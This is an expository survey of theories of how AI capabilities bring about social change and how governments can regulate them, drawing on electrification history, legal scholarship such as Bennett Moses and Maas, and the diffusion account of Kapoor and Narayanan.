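# How AI Capabilities Change Society: The Main Theories and Their Use in Governance

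## What happens between a new capability and a changed society

Theories of AI and social change are accounts of when, how and why the capabilities of artificial intelligence (AI) systems change economies, institutions and everyday life. Economists, lawyers, computer scientists and historians of technology have produced them. The theories differ on how fast the change happens, what drives it and how much people can influence it. A government relies on such a theory, knowingly or not, whenever it decides whether to act on an AI system that has not yet had any effects.

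The process begins with a research method, such as training a neural network on a very large body of text. The method yields a capability, which is something a system can do whether or not anyone uses it for that, such as reading a page and judging how well it fits a description. The capability becomes an application when someone puts it to a particular use in a particular setting, such as screening job applicants. Adoption begins when employers start to use the application. Work and institutions may then reorganize around it. For example, personnel departments may shrink, applicants may write for a machine reader, and courts may decide who is responsible for a discriminatory rejection. Society changes only after this, when different people get hired or people look for work differently.

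Scholars call the outcome sociotechnical change, meaning a change that a technology makes possible in what people can do, how they behave or how they relate to one another. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a society, including the changes in work and organisation that make it useful. Some scholars divide the chain differently. For example, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas uses four levels, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use stages of diffusion. Any step may fail to lead to the next.

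### Electric motors in factories

American factories switched from steam to electricity between about 1880 and 1930, and economists have used the episode ever since to show how long the later steps can take. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) traced the change using reports by engineers and factory owners. Before electricity, a steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion to the machines, which had to stand in rows along the shafts. The whole apparatus turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a broken shaft stopped every machine in the room.

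Factories probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883, when most motors had less than one horsepower. Frank Sprague introduced reliable, more powerful motors in 1885, but owners at first only replaced the steam engine with a motor and left every shaft and belt in place. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. In 1891 steam was still cheaper for anyone who needed a lot of power, so many large plants had no reason to make even this change. A later arrangement gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. It typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs.

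The big gain came from putting a motor on each machine. With no shafts overhead, managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, run cranes anywhere in the building and move one machine without disturbing the rest. Manufacturers who tried it estimated at engineering meetings that they got 20 or 30 percent more output from the same floor space, machinery and workforce. Yet in the 1890s most engineers advised against separate motors for all but the largest machines, because they needed far more total capacity than one motor shared by a group. Electric drive accounted for less than 5 percent of factory power capacity in 1899, 25 percent in 1909 and about 78 percent in 1929. One shoe factory in Maine kept its electrically driven line shafts until 1962.

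Productivity took even longer to respond. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that manufacturing output grew by less than one percent a year relative to capital and labour for about three decades, and then by more than five percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Electricity already supplied just over half of factory power in 1919, so adoption figures from that year would not have shown that most of the benefit was still to come.

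David and Wright attribute most of the delay in electrifying factories to old plants that still worked and were not worth replacing, but they reject a purely technological explanation. Electricity became cheaper after 1914–17 partly because political changes let utilities escape regulation by town governments. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the real hourly wage in industry was 50 to 70 percent higher than a decade earlier, which changed whom factories hired and how long workers stayed.

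### What makes an account explicit

An explicit account of social change has four parts: a mechanism, the conditions under which it works, an expected timing, and an observation that would count against the account. The account of factory electrification has all four. Electric motors raise output because machines no longer have to stand along a shaft. This works where power is cheap and firms are building new plants. It takes decades because old plants have to wear out first. It would count against the account if the industries that electrified least had gained as much as those that electrified most. David and Wright ran a similar test and found that the productivity of capital rose with electrification across industries, more strongly as the 1920s went on. That is a correlation, and wages were rising in the same factories at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from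 electricity.

Much public talk about AI would fail this test. The historian G. Pascal Zachary, in Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026), discusses a video lecture in which the US senator Bernie Sanders said that everybody agrees AI and robotics will have a transformative impact. It is hard to think of evidence that would count against that claim. But Sanders also warned of perhaps 100 million lost jobs within ten years, which people can check because it gives a number and a date.

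The missing parts matter because they are often the source of the disagreement. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, traces rival approaches to policy to different views of how the technology will develop, who will deploy it and when intervention can work. Two people with the same values may want opposite laws because they disagree about one link in the chain, and they will not discover this unless one of them states it.

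### The Collingridge dilemma

Long delays between a new capability and its consequences make a technology hard to govern. The British scholar David Collingridge gave the standard account of this problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, society can still control it but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", as Genus and Stirling quote him in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. An inspector who visited Taftville in 1895 would have seen that a motor had replaced a steam engine, but would have seen no sign of what the factory would be like in 1929.

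*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, separates the dilemma into two requirements, knowledge and control, and examines some forty years of environmental and safety regulation. Regulators have done better than the dilemma suggests. A new industrial process may emit a familiar pollutant, in which case regulators know what to look for. Nobody can fully predict how a nuclear plant will fail, but engineers can add many layers of precaution because the plants are few, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules.

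The article is more pessimistic about controlling versatile capabilities, whose harm depends on how people use them, and loose collections of techniques that share a single name, such as AI. Rules aimed at the technology itself tend to restrict the wrong things, so control shifts to its uses. These are scattered and hard to monitor, and rules about them conflict with people's liberties.

People draw different lessons from the dilemma. A 2018 post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most regulation of the internet, treats it as an implicit case for precaution, which means holding a technology back until its developers prove it harmless. As Genus and Stirling read him, Collingridge instead wanted decisions that are easy to reverse. This meant keeping several options open, choosing many small installations over a few enormous ones, and continuing to scrutinize technologies already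 in place. Genus and Stirling also note that he never explained how to work out in advance who counts as affected, or how such people could get a hearing against powerful interests.

### Does technology drive society?

All of this assumes that steering is possible. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. The sociologist Sally Wyatt, whom Technology Liberation Front quotes, finds two claims in it. The first is that inventors and engineers follow a technical logic independent of social forces, and the second is that technological change causes social change. One can accept the second claim without accepting the first.

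Social constructivists take the opposite view, that societies shape technologies. They study who decided what, and they find rival designs, dead ends and detours. The shape of the bicycle, for example, was not fixed in advance. Zachary reports that some version of this view prevails among scholars but is almost absent from the public debate about AI, where politicians and engineers describe AI as a force that people can only adapt to. He also repeats a complaint by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who thought the constructivists' concepts were useful for reconstructing past choices but "distinctly impotent" for present ones.

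Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a position between the two camps in a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. He argued that military and economic competition forces people to adopt new technologies, because once one group adopts something that gives it an advantage, the others must follow or lose resources to that group. He was responding to the common saying among historians that technology merely opens a door. He also thinks the constructivists were wrong to dismiss large historical patterns that their methods, ethnography and close narrative, could not have detected. He reports their answer that describing AI as inevitable deprives citizens of the chance to imagine it differently.

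Dafoe's version has the advantage of stating a mechanism, which implies that people should have more choice where competition is weak or where a rule binds all the competitors at once. Electrification looks like a mixed case. Most factory power became electric, but utility regulation and immigration law strongly affected when the gains came and how large they were. The historian Merritt Roe Smith calls the middle position soft determinism, the view that technology drives social change and also responds to social pressure.

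### Three ways of looking at the same system

Theorists also expect different things from AI because they compare it with different precedents. In the 2022 handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe sets out three comparisons, which he calls lenses.

One approach compares AI to electricity, steam engines and other general-purpose technologies, which people use across most of the economy and which prompt further inventions. Early versions of these technologies tend to look harmless and not very useful, and their effects build up over generations of improvement and adaptation. A theorist who makes this comparison expects economic growth, but also displaced workers, political resistance from people who stand to lose, and rivalry between states over a technology their armies need. Dafoe thinks the changes will probably come faster with AI than with most earlier general-purpose technologies.

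If AI is an information technology like the telegraph or the internet, a few firms will tend to dominate and incomes will become less equal, because developing a service is very expensive but serving one more user costs almost nothing. Consumption may still become more equal, because information is easy to copy. A billionaire's films and navigation apps are largely the same as everyone else's. Information technologies also change who holds power. The telegraph and radio took away much of the independence of ambassadors and ship captains, and Dafoe expects remote and autonomous weapons to let commanders bypass officers who might refuse an order. He considers it too early to say whether AI will strengthen states overall.

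The third comparison is the least developed, and Dafoe suspects it is the most important. It treats AI as an intelligence technology, like bureaucracies, markets, military staffs and a monarch's chief adviser. All of these solve cognitive problems for somebody, and all can end up serving other ends. His examples include the accounting fraud at Enron and the trouble American presidents have had with their generals. An adviser usually knows things the ruler does not. An AI system might also be far more intelligent than the person in charge, who may not even know what to ask. This comparison emphasizes the problem of control and the question of whether machines will replace human thinking or make it more valuable.

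When an AI system can write working software, someone who compares AI to electricity will ask when companies will reorganise around it. Someone who compares it to the telegraph will ask who owns it, and someone who compares it to bureaucracies will ask whether it does what its owners intend. These questions are compatible, and Dafoe means the lenses to overlap. The lenses are not yet explicit accounts, because they describe mechanisms but are very vague about timing, and he asks readers to treat their claims as hypotheses.

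### Capability, application, incident

A government can step in at different points along the chain. Self-driving cars, one of Dafoe's examples, illustrate three of them. Perceiving a road and steering along it is a capability, and a regulator can test it in a simulator before anyone buys a car. A car that drives itself while its owner sits at the wheel is an application, which raises questions about the owner's attention and privacy. A crash is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused, or nearly caused, identifiable harm. Responding to one requires stored data, an investigation and a way to divide liability between maker and user.

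After a crash, a government can examine the harm. If it acts on a capability before any harm occurs, it has to guess who will use the capability, for what, and how everyone else will adjust. That guess is a theory of social change, even if nobody has written it down.

There are five competing explicit accounts of how a new AI capability changes society. In the legal account, lawmakers should focus on sociotechnical change rather than on the technology itself. In the diffusion account, society changes only as fast as people and organisations adopt AI and adapt to it, which could take decades. Proponents of the acceleration account expect automated AI research, in which AI systems design and improve AI systems, to bring the later changes much sooner. Economic models divide production into tasks and derive output and wages from the tasks that machines take over and from bottlenecks, the unimproved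 steps that limit the gain from improving the others. In the institutional account, the outcome depends on who has power over AI and on the institutions through which people contest it.

Two ways of governing AI do not need an account of how a new capability changes society. One is to regulate applications by setting rules for particular uses, such as hiring or lending. The other is incident response, which starts with harm that has happened, or nearly happened, and works back to what should change.

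## Regulating the social change instead of the technology

Nobody needs a legal rule about something until technology makes it possible. No court had to decide whether a human embryo in a laboratory dish was a person or property until doctors could put one there. *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?* (Bennett Moses, 2007) built a general account of new technology and legal change on this observation, and other legal scholars have since extended the approach to AI.

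Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, defines technology as the tools, techniques, products and processes that extend what humans can physically do. She leaves out bureaucracy, corporate organisation and law, which some writers also call technologies. Lawyers usually specialise in one technology or one branch of law, so they rarely notice when very different inventions cause the same problems. Her main examples are railways and in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body.

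### Four reasons to change the law

The most obvious reason is that people are doing something new that needs its own rules. Trains collided with pedestrians, vehicles, workers and animals, and in 1893 the US Congress passed a safety law specifically for railroads. IVF raised worries about health and social effects, and governments came under pressure to ban or at least regulate it.

Sometimes people are unsure whether an existing rule covers new conduct. Railway companies made agreements with landowners to run trains across their land, and it was unclear whether such an agreement created a property right or only a promise between the two parties. An English court refused to recognise a property right in 1834, but another recognised one in a somewhat different case in 1842. The legal status of an embryo created by in vitro fertilisation was similarly uncertain.

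A rule can also cover too much or too little because lawmakers did not foresee the new conduct. Carriers of goods traditionally had to deliver to the customer's premises, which was impractical for a railway. In most places stealing an embryo carried no criminal penalty, while at least one court held that a woman who used a donor's sperm to conceive had committed adultery. AI has created similar problems. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026) notes that maritime law long defined a ship as a "manned" vessel, and that many states make it a crime to leave a car unattended, a rule that fits driverless cars poorly.

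Finally, a rule may remain in force after its justification has gone. Property law assumed that a right to cross someone's land belonged to one person only, unless that person owned land nearby, which was sensible for neighbours but not for a railway company. The adultery ruling could also belong in this category, since the law of adultery dates from a time when a woman could not conceive by another man without having sex with him. One case may therefore fall under two categories, while many inventions, such as Bennett Moses's example of the electric can opener, fall under none.

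She thinks one of the greatest benefits of such a theory is that it keeps people from exaggerating. Journalists used to ask the law professor James Boyle for the "Internet angle" on ordinary crimes that happened to involve an email, such as a murderer using one to lure a victim to a meeting. They would not have asked for a telephone angle if the murderer had phoned. A Massachusetts court had little difficulty deciding whether a typed name at the end of an email could be a signature, because earlier courts had accepted typed names on telegrams. Old laws usually apply to new circumstances without confusing anyone. Chesterman takes a similar view of AI, which mostly speeds up and transforms activities that legal systems already cover. He thinks governments can deal with bias and unsafe products mainly by making sure that human rights law and product liability law apply to AI.

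People who call for new laws may stand to gain from them. Leenes (2026), in *Regulating the new*, a textbook on technology regulation, notes that in 2016 the head of Google's self-driving car programme urged Congress to create a single national framework, while Uber was backing state rules for ride-hailing. Leenes remarks that when such companies call for regulation, they mean regulation that works to their advantage. Both industries eventually got new rules, but that does not show whether the old ones would have been adequate. For AI-generated art, he takes a 2023 US Supreme Court ruling as a first hint that existing law can cope. The court applied ordinary copyright doctrine in deciding against Andy Warhol's foundation over its licensing of a portrait of the musician Prince. This is weak evidence, because Warhol made his portrait without AI, and the ruling offers little guidance on how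 courts should treat a model trained on millions of pictures.

Leenes also quotes a later essay in which Bennett Moses proposes talking about "adjusting law and regulation for sociotechnical change" instead of "regulating technology". For example, a self-driving car's colour and number of wheels are irrelevant to the law, but the absence of a driver matters a great deal.

### Choosing a response

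Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, offer judges and lawmakers a procedure that starts by identifying which kind of doubt a technology has raised. Application uncertainty is doubt about whether and how existing law applies. Normative uncertainty is doubt about whether the law still achieves its purpose. Institutional uncertainty is doubt about who has the authority, competence and legitimacy to decide. Cryptocurrency has raised much institutional uncertainty because different regulators have classified it as a currency, a security and a commodity, as Hopster and Maas (2023) note in *The technology triad*. A self-steering cargo ship could raise all three kinds of doubt. Lawyers would argue over whether it is legally a ship, whether safety rules written for a crew still protect anyone, and whether a port, a parliament or an international body should decide.

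Lawmakers then have to decide whether to be permissive or precautionary, a choice that Crootof and Ard think people often make without noticing. A permissive approach leaves the people a technology harms to campaign for a rule, while a precautionary one leaves those who profit from it to campaign for permission. The two groups may differ greatly in size and political power, which affects whether early mistakes are corrected. A handful of companies with a lot at stake will usually organise faster than millions of people who each lose a little, so a rule that is too lax may well last longer than one that is too strict.

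Crootof and Ard turn to the response only after this. Lawmakers and judges can stretch existing law, write new law or rethink the whole system of regulation. They stretch existing law by analogy, as the US Supreme Court did in 2013 when it treated taking DNA with a mouth swab as the modern equivalent of taking fingerprints. An analogy can stay entrenched after it stops fitting, so Crootof and Ard want legal decision-makers to re-examine their analogies regularly. New law can be worded too broadly, and Chesterman's example is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984. Read literally, it put people at risk of prison for sharing a password with a spouse.

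Crootof and Ard deny that some technologies are exceptional and therefore need special treatment. In their view, any technology can raise any of these doubts as its uses change. This makes the procedure widely applicable, but it also gives lawmakers no reason to expect more trouble from AI than from any other technology. To find such a reason, they need some account of what AI in particular makes possible.

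### Maas's four levels

In his book chapter *Aligning AI Regulation to Sociotechnical Change* (2021), Matthijs Maas argues that policymakers who take AI applications or legal fields one at a time treat connected problems separately. He wants them to look also at "how, when, and why" AI applications enable patterns of sociotechnical change. Maas began this work in his PhD dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Governance under Change*, submitted in Copenhagen in 2020, and developed it further in his book *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025).

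Maas divides AI into four levels, which Rayón-Viña (2026) summarises in *A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance*. From lowest to highest, they are techniques (algorithms and methods), capabilities, applications and sociotechnical impacts. Maas includes changes in structures of power among the sociotechnical impacts.

Voice cloning shows why technique, capability, application and impact need separating. The technique, training a neural network on recordings of speech, produces the capability to imitate a particular person's voice. One application gives patients who have lost the ability to speak something close to their old voice, and another lets a criminal telephone a pensioner and pretend to be her grandson. The impact might be that families stop trusting a familiar voice on the phone. A ban on the technique would hurt patients as well as criminals, whereas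 a rule against impersonating people for money, which most countries already have, would not affect the patients.

Maas draws the same lesson for the most advanced AI. In a blog post, *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, he calls "technology" the most misused word in technology law. Chesterman describes him as sceptical of banning techniques, because most of them have both civilian and military uses or do not correspond neatly to any particular harm. Rules that rely on technical measurements can also become outdated very quickly. In the post, Maas gives the example of the American threshold for what counted as a supercomputer, which officials revised six times in about a decade. The threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second in 1991 and 85,000 million by 2001.

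### Six kinds of problem

A social change is not a reason for regulation just because it is large. Maas holds that the need to intervene arises when the change creates a certain kind of problem, and he distinguishes six kinds, which he calls problem logics. Ordinary cases, not taken from his book, show how they differ:

- Ethical challenges: a program that screens job applicants turns down qualified people from an ethnic minority more often than others.
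- Security threats: fraudsters use a cloned voice to empty somebody's bank account.
- Physical safety risks: a self-driving car mistakes a lorry for open sky and drives into it.
- Structural changes: rival armies let AI speed up their decisions, so that in a crisis each government has minutes instead of days to think, even though every system works exactly as its makers intended.
- Common benefits: several countries could use AI to spot epidemics early, but only if they share medical data, and each waits for the others to go first.
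- Disruption of governance: judges can no longer rely on video recordings, because anyone can fabricate one.

The classification matters because different problems need different remedies. More testing makes a car safer but would not help the two armies, whose systems have no faults to fix. They would need an agreement with each other. To prevent the fraud, a government has to plan for an intelligent opponent who will look for ways around each new safeguard. The epidemic case involves no harmful act to prohibit, so the countries need to cooperate on something they all want.

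An application can also fall under several headings. Software that picks targets for an army is a safety risk if it makes errors, an ethical challenge if nobody is accountable for the deaths, and a structural change if it makes wars easier to start. Rayón-Viña suggests asking which logic prevails in a given case, but ministries are likely to disagree. A defence ministry might treat the software as a safety issue, while a foreign ministry might treat it as part of an arms race.

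Lists of this kind are also limited because people draw them up from problems they already know. *'Solving for X?'* (2021) criticizes AI governance in general for focusing mostly on discrete clusters of problems defined in advance, and proposes a framework for finding problems as well as solving them. Maas's broad category of structural change can include some unexpected problems, but its breadth gives officials little idea of what to look for.

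The 2025 book gives disruption of governance its own chapter because it affects the tools that lawmakers would use on everything else. In Rayón-Viña's summary, AI may open gaps that force the law to develop, automate or replace established legal practices, and help to destroy existing legal regimes. That destruction can happen because political interests block an update, or because someone uses AI to undermine trust in elections or exploit the weak points of international institutions. Maas adds that AI governance will have to fit in with many existing treaties and organisations, in areas such as trade, security, aviation and human rights. He expects no single world authority for AI, and he thinks a patchwork of institutions can adapt faster than such an authority could.

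### Triage, tailoring, timing and design

Maas claims four practical advantages for the approach, including triage and tailoring. Triage means deciding what deserves attention. Regulators have limited time, and Maas wants them to spend it on the technologies that disrupt society most, which may not be the ones that look most novel. Tailoring means fitting the rule to the problem and to the right point in the supply chain. A rule can apply upstream, to the companies that develop a model, or downstream, to the businesses and people who use it.

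Bennett Moses accepts the Collingridge dilemma about when to regulate, but usefully adds that some laws may be needed well before a practice becomes socially acceptable, if it ever does. California, for example, prohibits the cloning of human beings. A legislature can do this without forecasting how quickly cloning would spread, because the objection is to the act itself, even if it happens only once. This reasoning doesn't apply to a technology whose harm depends on how many people use it.

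Design concerns how to write rules that last. The usual advice is to make them technology-neutral by specifying a result and leaving the means open. But a very general rule can cover too much, and a precise one goes out of date. Rayón-Viña considers this difficulty perhaps the most problematic part of Maas's approach. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, a companion article from 2007, Bennett Moses argues that drafting alone cannot solve it. She would rely on courts, administrative agencies and law reform bodies to keep adjusting the rules, so that the legal system as a whole treats different technologies fairly even when a particular statute is out of date.

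Maas says that regulation should be about social change, yet Chesterman reports that for advanced AI, Maas proposes to focus on capabilities, two levels further down. These claims seem to be in tension, but they are compatible if one separates the reason for a rule from its target. A government may worry that fewer people can trust what they hear, and still find it easiest to regulate the few companies that sell voice cloning. But the further the target is from the impact, the more intermediate steps the government has to predict. A rule about a capability that nobody has yet put to use requires much more prediction than a rule about fraud, which requires almost none.

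### Adding social disruption to the EU's test of risk

Some changes do no identifiable damage but leave people unsure what their own standards require. Hopster and Maas distinguish first-order problems, which existing norms can handle, from second-order disruptions, which put the norms themselves in doubt. Whether an autonomous weapon complies with the laws of war is a first-order question if those laws still make sense for it. Some scholars argue that they do not, because there may be no one to hold responsible for what such a weapon does. Hopster and Maas add that law and morality change each other. They describe how the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, influenced what people mean by privacy after digital markets had challenged the old idea.

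*A Social Disruptiveness-Based Approach to AI Governance* (Marchiori, Hopster and colleagues, 2025) argues that European regulators should take account of this sort of disruption. It supports the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, but argues that assessing risk misses some of the wider effects on society. It proposes adding an approach based on social disruptiveness, for disruptions that legal rules do not easily capture but that are of great ethical concern. The response would involve ethics and changes in people's own habits as well as law.

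Such an assessment might pick up, for example, that a companion chatbot has changed what teenagers expect from a friend. A chatbot could do this even if it were safe, respected privacy, never encouraged self-harm and passed every risk test. No agency could easily say what rule the chatbot had broken, or whether the change was bad.

Social disruptiveness is hard to turn into a legal test because a company needs to know in advance whether its product will pass. Injuries and wrongful rejections can be counted, but Hopster and Maas define disruptive change by the uncertainty and disorientation it causes, which are hard to measure before the product is on sale. Some disruption is also welcome. IVF unsettled ideas about parenthood, and few people today wish a regulator had stopped it for that reason. Social disruptiveness therefore makes more sense as a reason to begin a public inquiry than as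 a reason to refuse a licence.

### A worked example: AI-generated music

The music streaming service Deezer said in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks make up more than half of all uploads on peak days but only 1 to 3 percent of plays, and in 2025 up to 85 percent of those plays were fraudulent. Deezer labels the tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations.

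Going through Maas's levels leads to a different conclusion from the one a legislator might reach after hearing only about the uploads, which is that machines are replacing musicians and the law should restrict music generators.

At the level of technique, developers train a model on existing recordings, which raises the legal question of whether they need the musicians' permission. That question does not depend on Deezer's figures, since it would be just as pressing if nobody uploaded any songs. The capability is to produce a finished track from a written description. Leenes used it to make his students an album about technology regulation, with ChatGPT writing lyrics based on his textbook chapters and a generator called Suno setting them to music. The album does not seem to have left anyone worse off, but a rule against the capability would have prevented it.

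Most of the visible harm comes from one application, uploading tracks to collect money for fake plays. Where a service pays musicians from a common pool according to their share of plays, each fake play takes a little money from everybody else. The deception is the same whether a person or a machine wrote the song. AI makes it easier, because a fraudster can spread the fake plays over thousands of tracks so that none looks suspiciously popular. A fitting rule would target the fake plays, for instance by requiring services to detect them and withhold payment. Laws against fraud may already be enough, in which case the remaining problem is enforcement. Bennett Moses warns against looking for an internet angle in cases like this.

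In 2023 the songwriter T Bone Burnett and the film producer Jonathan Taplin warned in a letter to the Washington Post, which Leenes cites, that AI-generated work endangers artists' income on a massive scale. If 85 percent of plays of AI tracks on Deezer were still fake in 2026, real listening to them would make up only 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all plays on the service. That share is too small to support a rule protecting musicians from being replaced there. But Deezer keeps the share down by not recommending AI tracks, so listeners rarely come across them. The figures also leave out music for advertisements, games and shops, where buyers may care less about who made it. Labelling therefore seems reasonable, because it lets listeners choose, but stronger rules would need evidence about musicians' earnings, which upload counts cannot provide.

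### Who has the power, and who has the staff

In this example, Deezer itself decided to remove AI songs from its recommendations, and no law was needed. Chesterman mainly criticizes Maas for paying too little attention to such decisions by companies. Maas's book uses the word "we" more than 400 times, mostly to mean whoever ought to govern AI, and Chesterman objects that this hides the differences between states, international institutions and technology companies. A few companies decide what the most advanced AI systems can do, how fast to build them and when to release them. In the 2024 Global Digital Compact, UN member states committed to making their digital legislation comply with human rights law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights.

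Maas does acknowledge the role of the private sector, and he briefly discusses regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. Chesterman imagines him replying that the book is about the technology, not the people who develop it. But in giving that reply, Maas would be conceding that the four levels describe what AI does and leave out who controls each level. That matters because a rule aimed at three companies will meet a different kind of resistance from one aimed at three million users. Chesterman also thinks states still have considerable power, citing US restrictions on exports of advanced chips, but he objects that having this power does not give them a reason to use it for a common purpose.

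The objection seems right about Maas, but it weakens the legal account as a whole less, because Crootof and Ard already ask who would have to campaign for a change in the rules and how well they could organise. Someone could ask the same questions at each of Maas's levels. The classification would still be useful, but anyone applying it would have to find a place where somebody is able and willing to impose a rule, as well as the best place for it.

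Rayón-Viña argues that many public administrations lack the analytical skill to work out which kind of problem prevails and coordinate a response across several sectors, particularly when they are short of specialists and under political pressure. Maas proposes involving epistemic communities, which are networks of people with recognised expertise in a policy area. Rayón-Viña objects that Maas does not explain in detail how to build this capacity, or who would pay for the experts and supervise them. She also doubts that those who profit from secrecy or from the speed of change have any incentive to accept limits voluntarily.

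The Deezer case supports her argument. The analysis depended on knowing the share of plays and how many were fake. The company had this information, but an outside regulator would not. Without it, a ministry would have seen only the large number of uploads. A small administration could reasonably prefer a cruder rule that it can enforce. However, the existing practice of regulating AI one application at a time also requires specialists, and different departments may repeat the same work.

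### Prediction or classification?

The legal account has several parts of an explicit account of social change. It has a clear mechanism, in which a technology removes a practical limit and rules written on the assumption that the limit would hold stop working as intended. It also has a condition, which is that the technology must make a new kind of conduct possible, as an electric can opener does not.

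Bennett Moses also claims that legal problems appear before a technology has spread, because its earliest users run into them. The first lawsuit over harm to an IVF embryo concerned events in 1973, about five years before the first IVF birth. English courts were hearing disputes over railway agreements before trains became a regular means of transport. These are only two technologies, and someone looking for early cases will tend to find them. Evidence that the main legal problems of several important technologies appeared only after most people were using them would count against her claim. Social media may be an example, since many of its harms come from millions of people using it at once. Chesterman describes the world as still struggling with those harms after two decades of inaction.

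Bennett Moses avoids this counterexample by limiting her subject. In *Recurring Dilemmas* she notes that many small improvements can together alter the economy and so lead to new tax or industrial laws. She sets these cases aside and considers only technologies that create a reason for legal change by their mere existence. That is a defensible choice for a lawyer, but it excludes much of what people expect from AI. If AI puts large numbers of people out of work, for example, it will probably do so through many small changes in how companies operate, each of which may raise no legal question when it first appears.

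Maas does include these cumulative effects, as structural change. He does not say how fast they will come, and the "when" in his "how, when, and why" mostly refers to the circumstances in which a change justifies a new rule. These scholars have little faith in forecasts. Bennett Moses thinks lawmakers who spend heavily on predicting technology are unlikely to get much for their money. Hopster and Maas write that it has usually been hard to predict how widely a society will adopt a technology, and harder still to predict the consequences.

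The legal account makes some predictions about law, but it mostly classifies changes in society rather than predicting them. Legislators can use it to see that AI-generated songs have so far caused more of a problem with fraud than with replacement. Whether these songs will account for 3 percent or 30 percent of real listening in 2030 depends on how quickly listeners, record companies and advertisers adopt them, which the legal account does almost nothing to predict.

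## Change at the pace of adoption

Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), make the fullest case for the diffusion account, in which society changes only as fast as people adopt AI and adapt to it. They expect AI to transform the economy as electricity did, but to take decades to do so even if AI research keeps advancing quickly. By "normal" they mean that AI will reach society by the same route as earlier general-purpose technologies, not that its effects will be small or easy to foresee.

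Interest in the theory of AI as normal technology surged in 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025) suggested that these new sympathisers may have misunderstood it. The theory describes a delay that comes after a capability exists, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against it.

### The older theory of diffusion

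Their framework adapts a theory that the American sociologist Everett Rogers set out in 1962. One study behind the theory found that Iowa farmers took more than a decade to switch to hybrid seed corn, even though it gave bigger harvests. Most heard about the seed years before they relied on it, and many first planted a small plot and watched how their neighbours got on. Rogers found that adoption tends to follow an S-shaped curve. A few people start, more join as they learn from people they know, and then adoption levels off. An innovation spreads faster if it is clearly better than what it replaces, fits existing habits, is easy to understand and try out, and has visible results.

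The political scientist Jeffrey Ding applied similar thinking to competition between countries. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, he showed that countries differ greatly in how well they spread innovations through their economies, and that this strongly affects their power and growth. Even supporters of American limits on chip exports to China expect them to widen the American lead by only a few months, and Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that this gain matters little if the benefits of AI take decades to arrive.

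### Four stages, each with its own delays

Kapoor and Narayanan divide the process into methods and capabilities, applications, early adoption, and adaptation. Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, which share the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrate these with programming. Large language models supply the capability, and a code editor with built-in AI is an application. In early adoption, individuals use the editor to make simple apps. Adaptation might eventually bring extreme personalisation, perhaps with software made to order for each user.

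The case for a speed limit is weakest at the first stage. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI researchers have often crowded around popular ideas and neglected neural networks for decades. They also cite an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. But citations measure attention, and AI systems have become far more capable while researchers kept using the transformer, a design from 2017. A better argument is that nobody yet knows whether some drugs or economic policies work, finding out requires trying them on people, and societies will not let AI developers multiply such experiments at will. Kapoor and Narayanan say their conclusion would hold even if progress in methods had no speed limit.

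Turning a capability into an application is slow because of what they call the capability-reliability gap. A system may be able to do a task but still fail too often for anyone to depend on it. This matters most for agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake ruins the task. It will finish a 50-step task only about 60 percent of the time (0.99 to the 50th power). With 99.9 percent reliability per step, it will finish about 95 percent of the time. This improvement would raise the agent's score on a test of single steps by less than one percentage point, but it could decide whether a company buys the product.

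Closing the gap takes practice in the real world, which is difficult where mistakes have serious consequences. The program AlphaZero needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better driving allowed more driving, which produced better data. But this took more than two decades, because no company could safely put thousands of cars that drove badly on the road. A paper by Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, described in Berkman Klein Center (2026), proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy. Kapoor and Narayanan summarise the results as showing that accuracy had risen drastically and reliability much more slowly.

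Tacit knowledge also slows the application of AI. Much of what people in an organisation know about their work is not written down, so a developer cannot simply train a model on it. The developer may have to learn by trial and error in each industry, or even each company, and privacy rules may stop companies from pooling what they learn. Exams test little of this knowledge. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests memorised law, and practising lawyers spend most of their day on other things.

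During early adoption, people have to learn when a product helps and when it misleads them. They are especially cautious where an error could ruin somebody's life. Kapoor and Narayanan collected about 50 uses of software that predicts what individuals will do, such as commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A hospital tool from the company Epic, meant to predict a life-threatening reaction to infection called sepsis, helps explain this caution. It did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already recognized.

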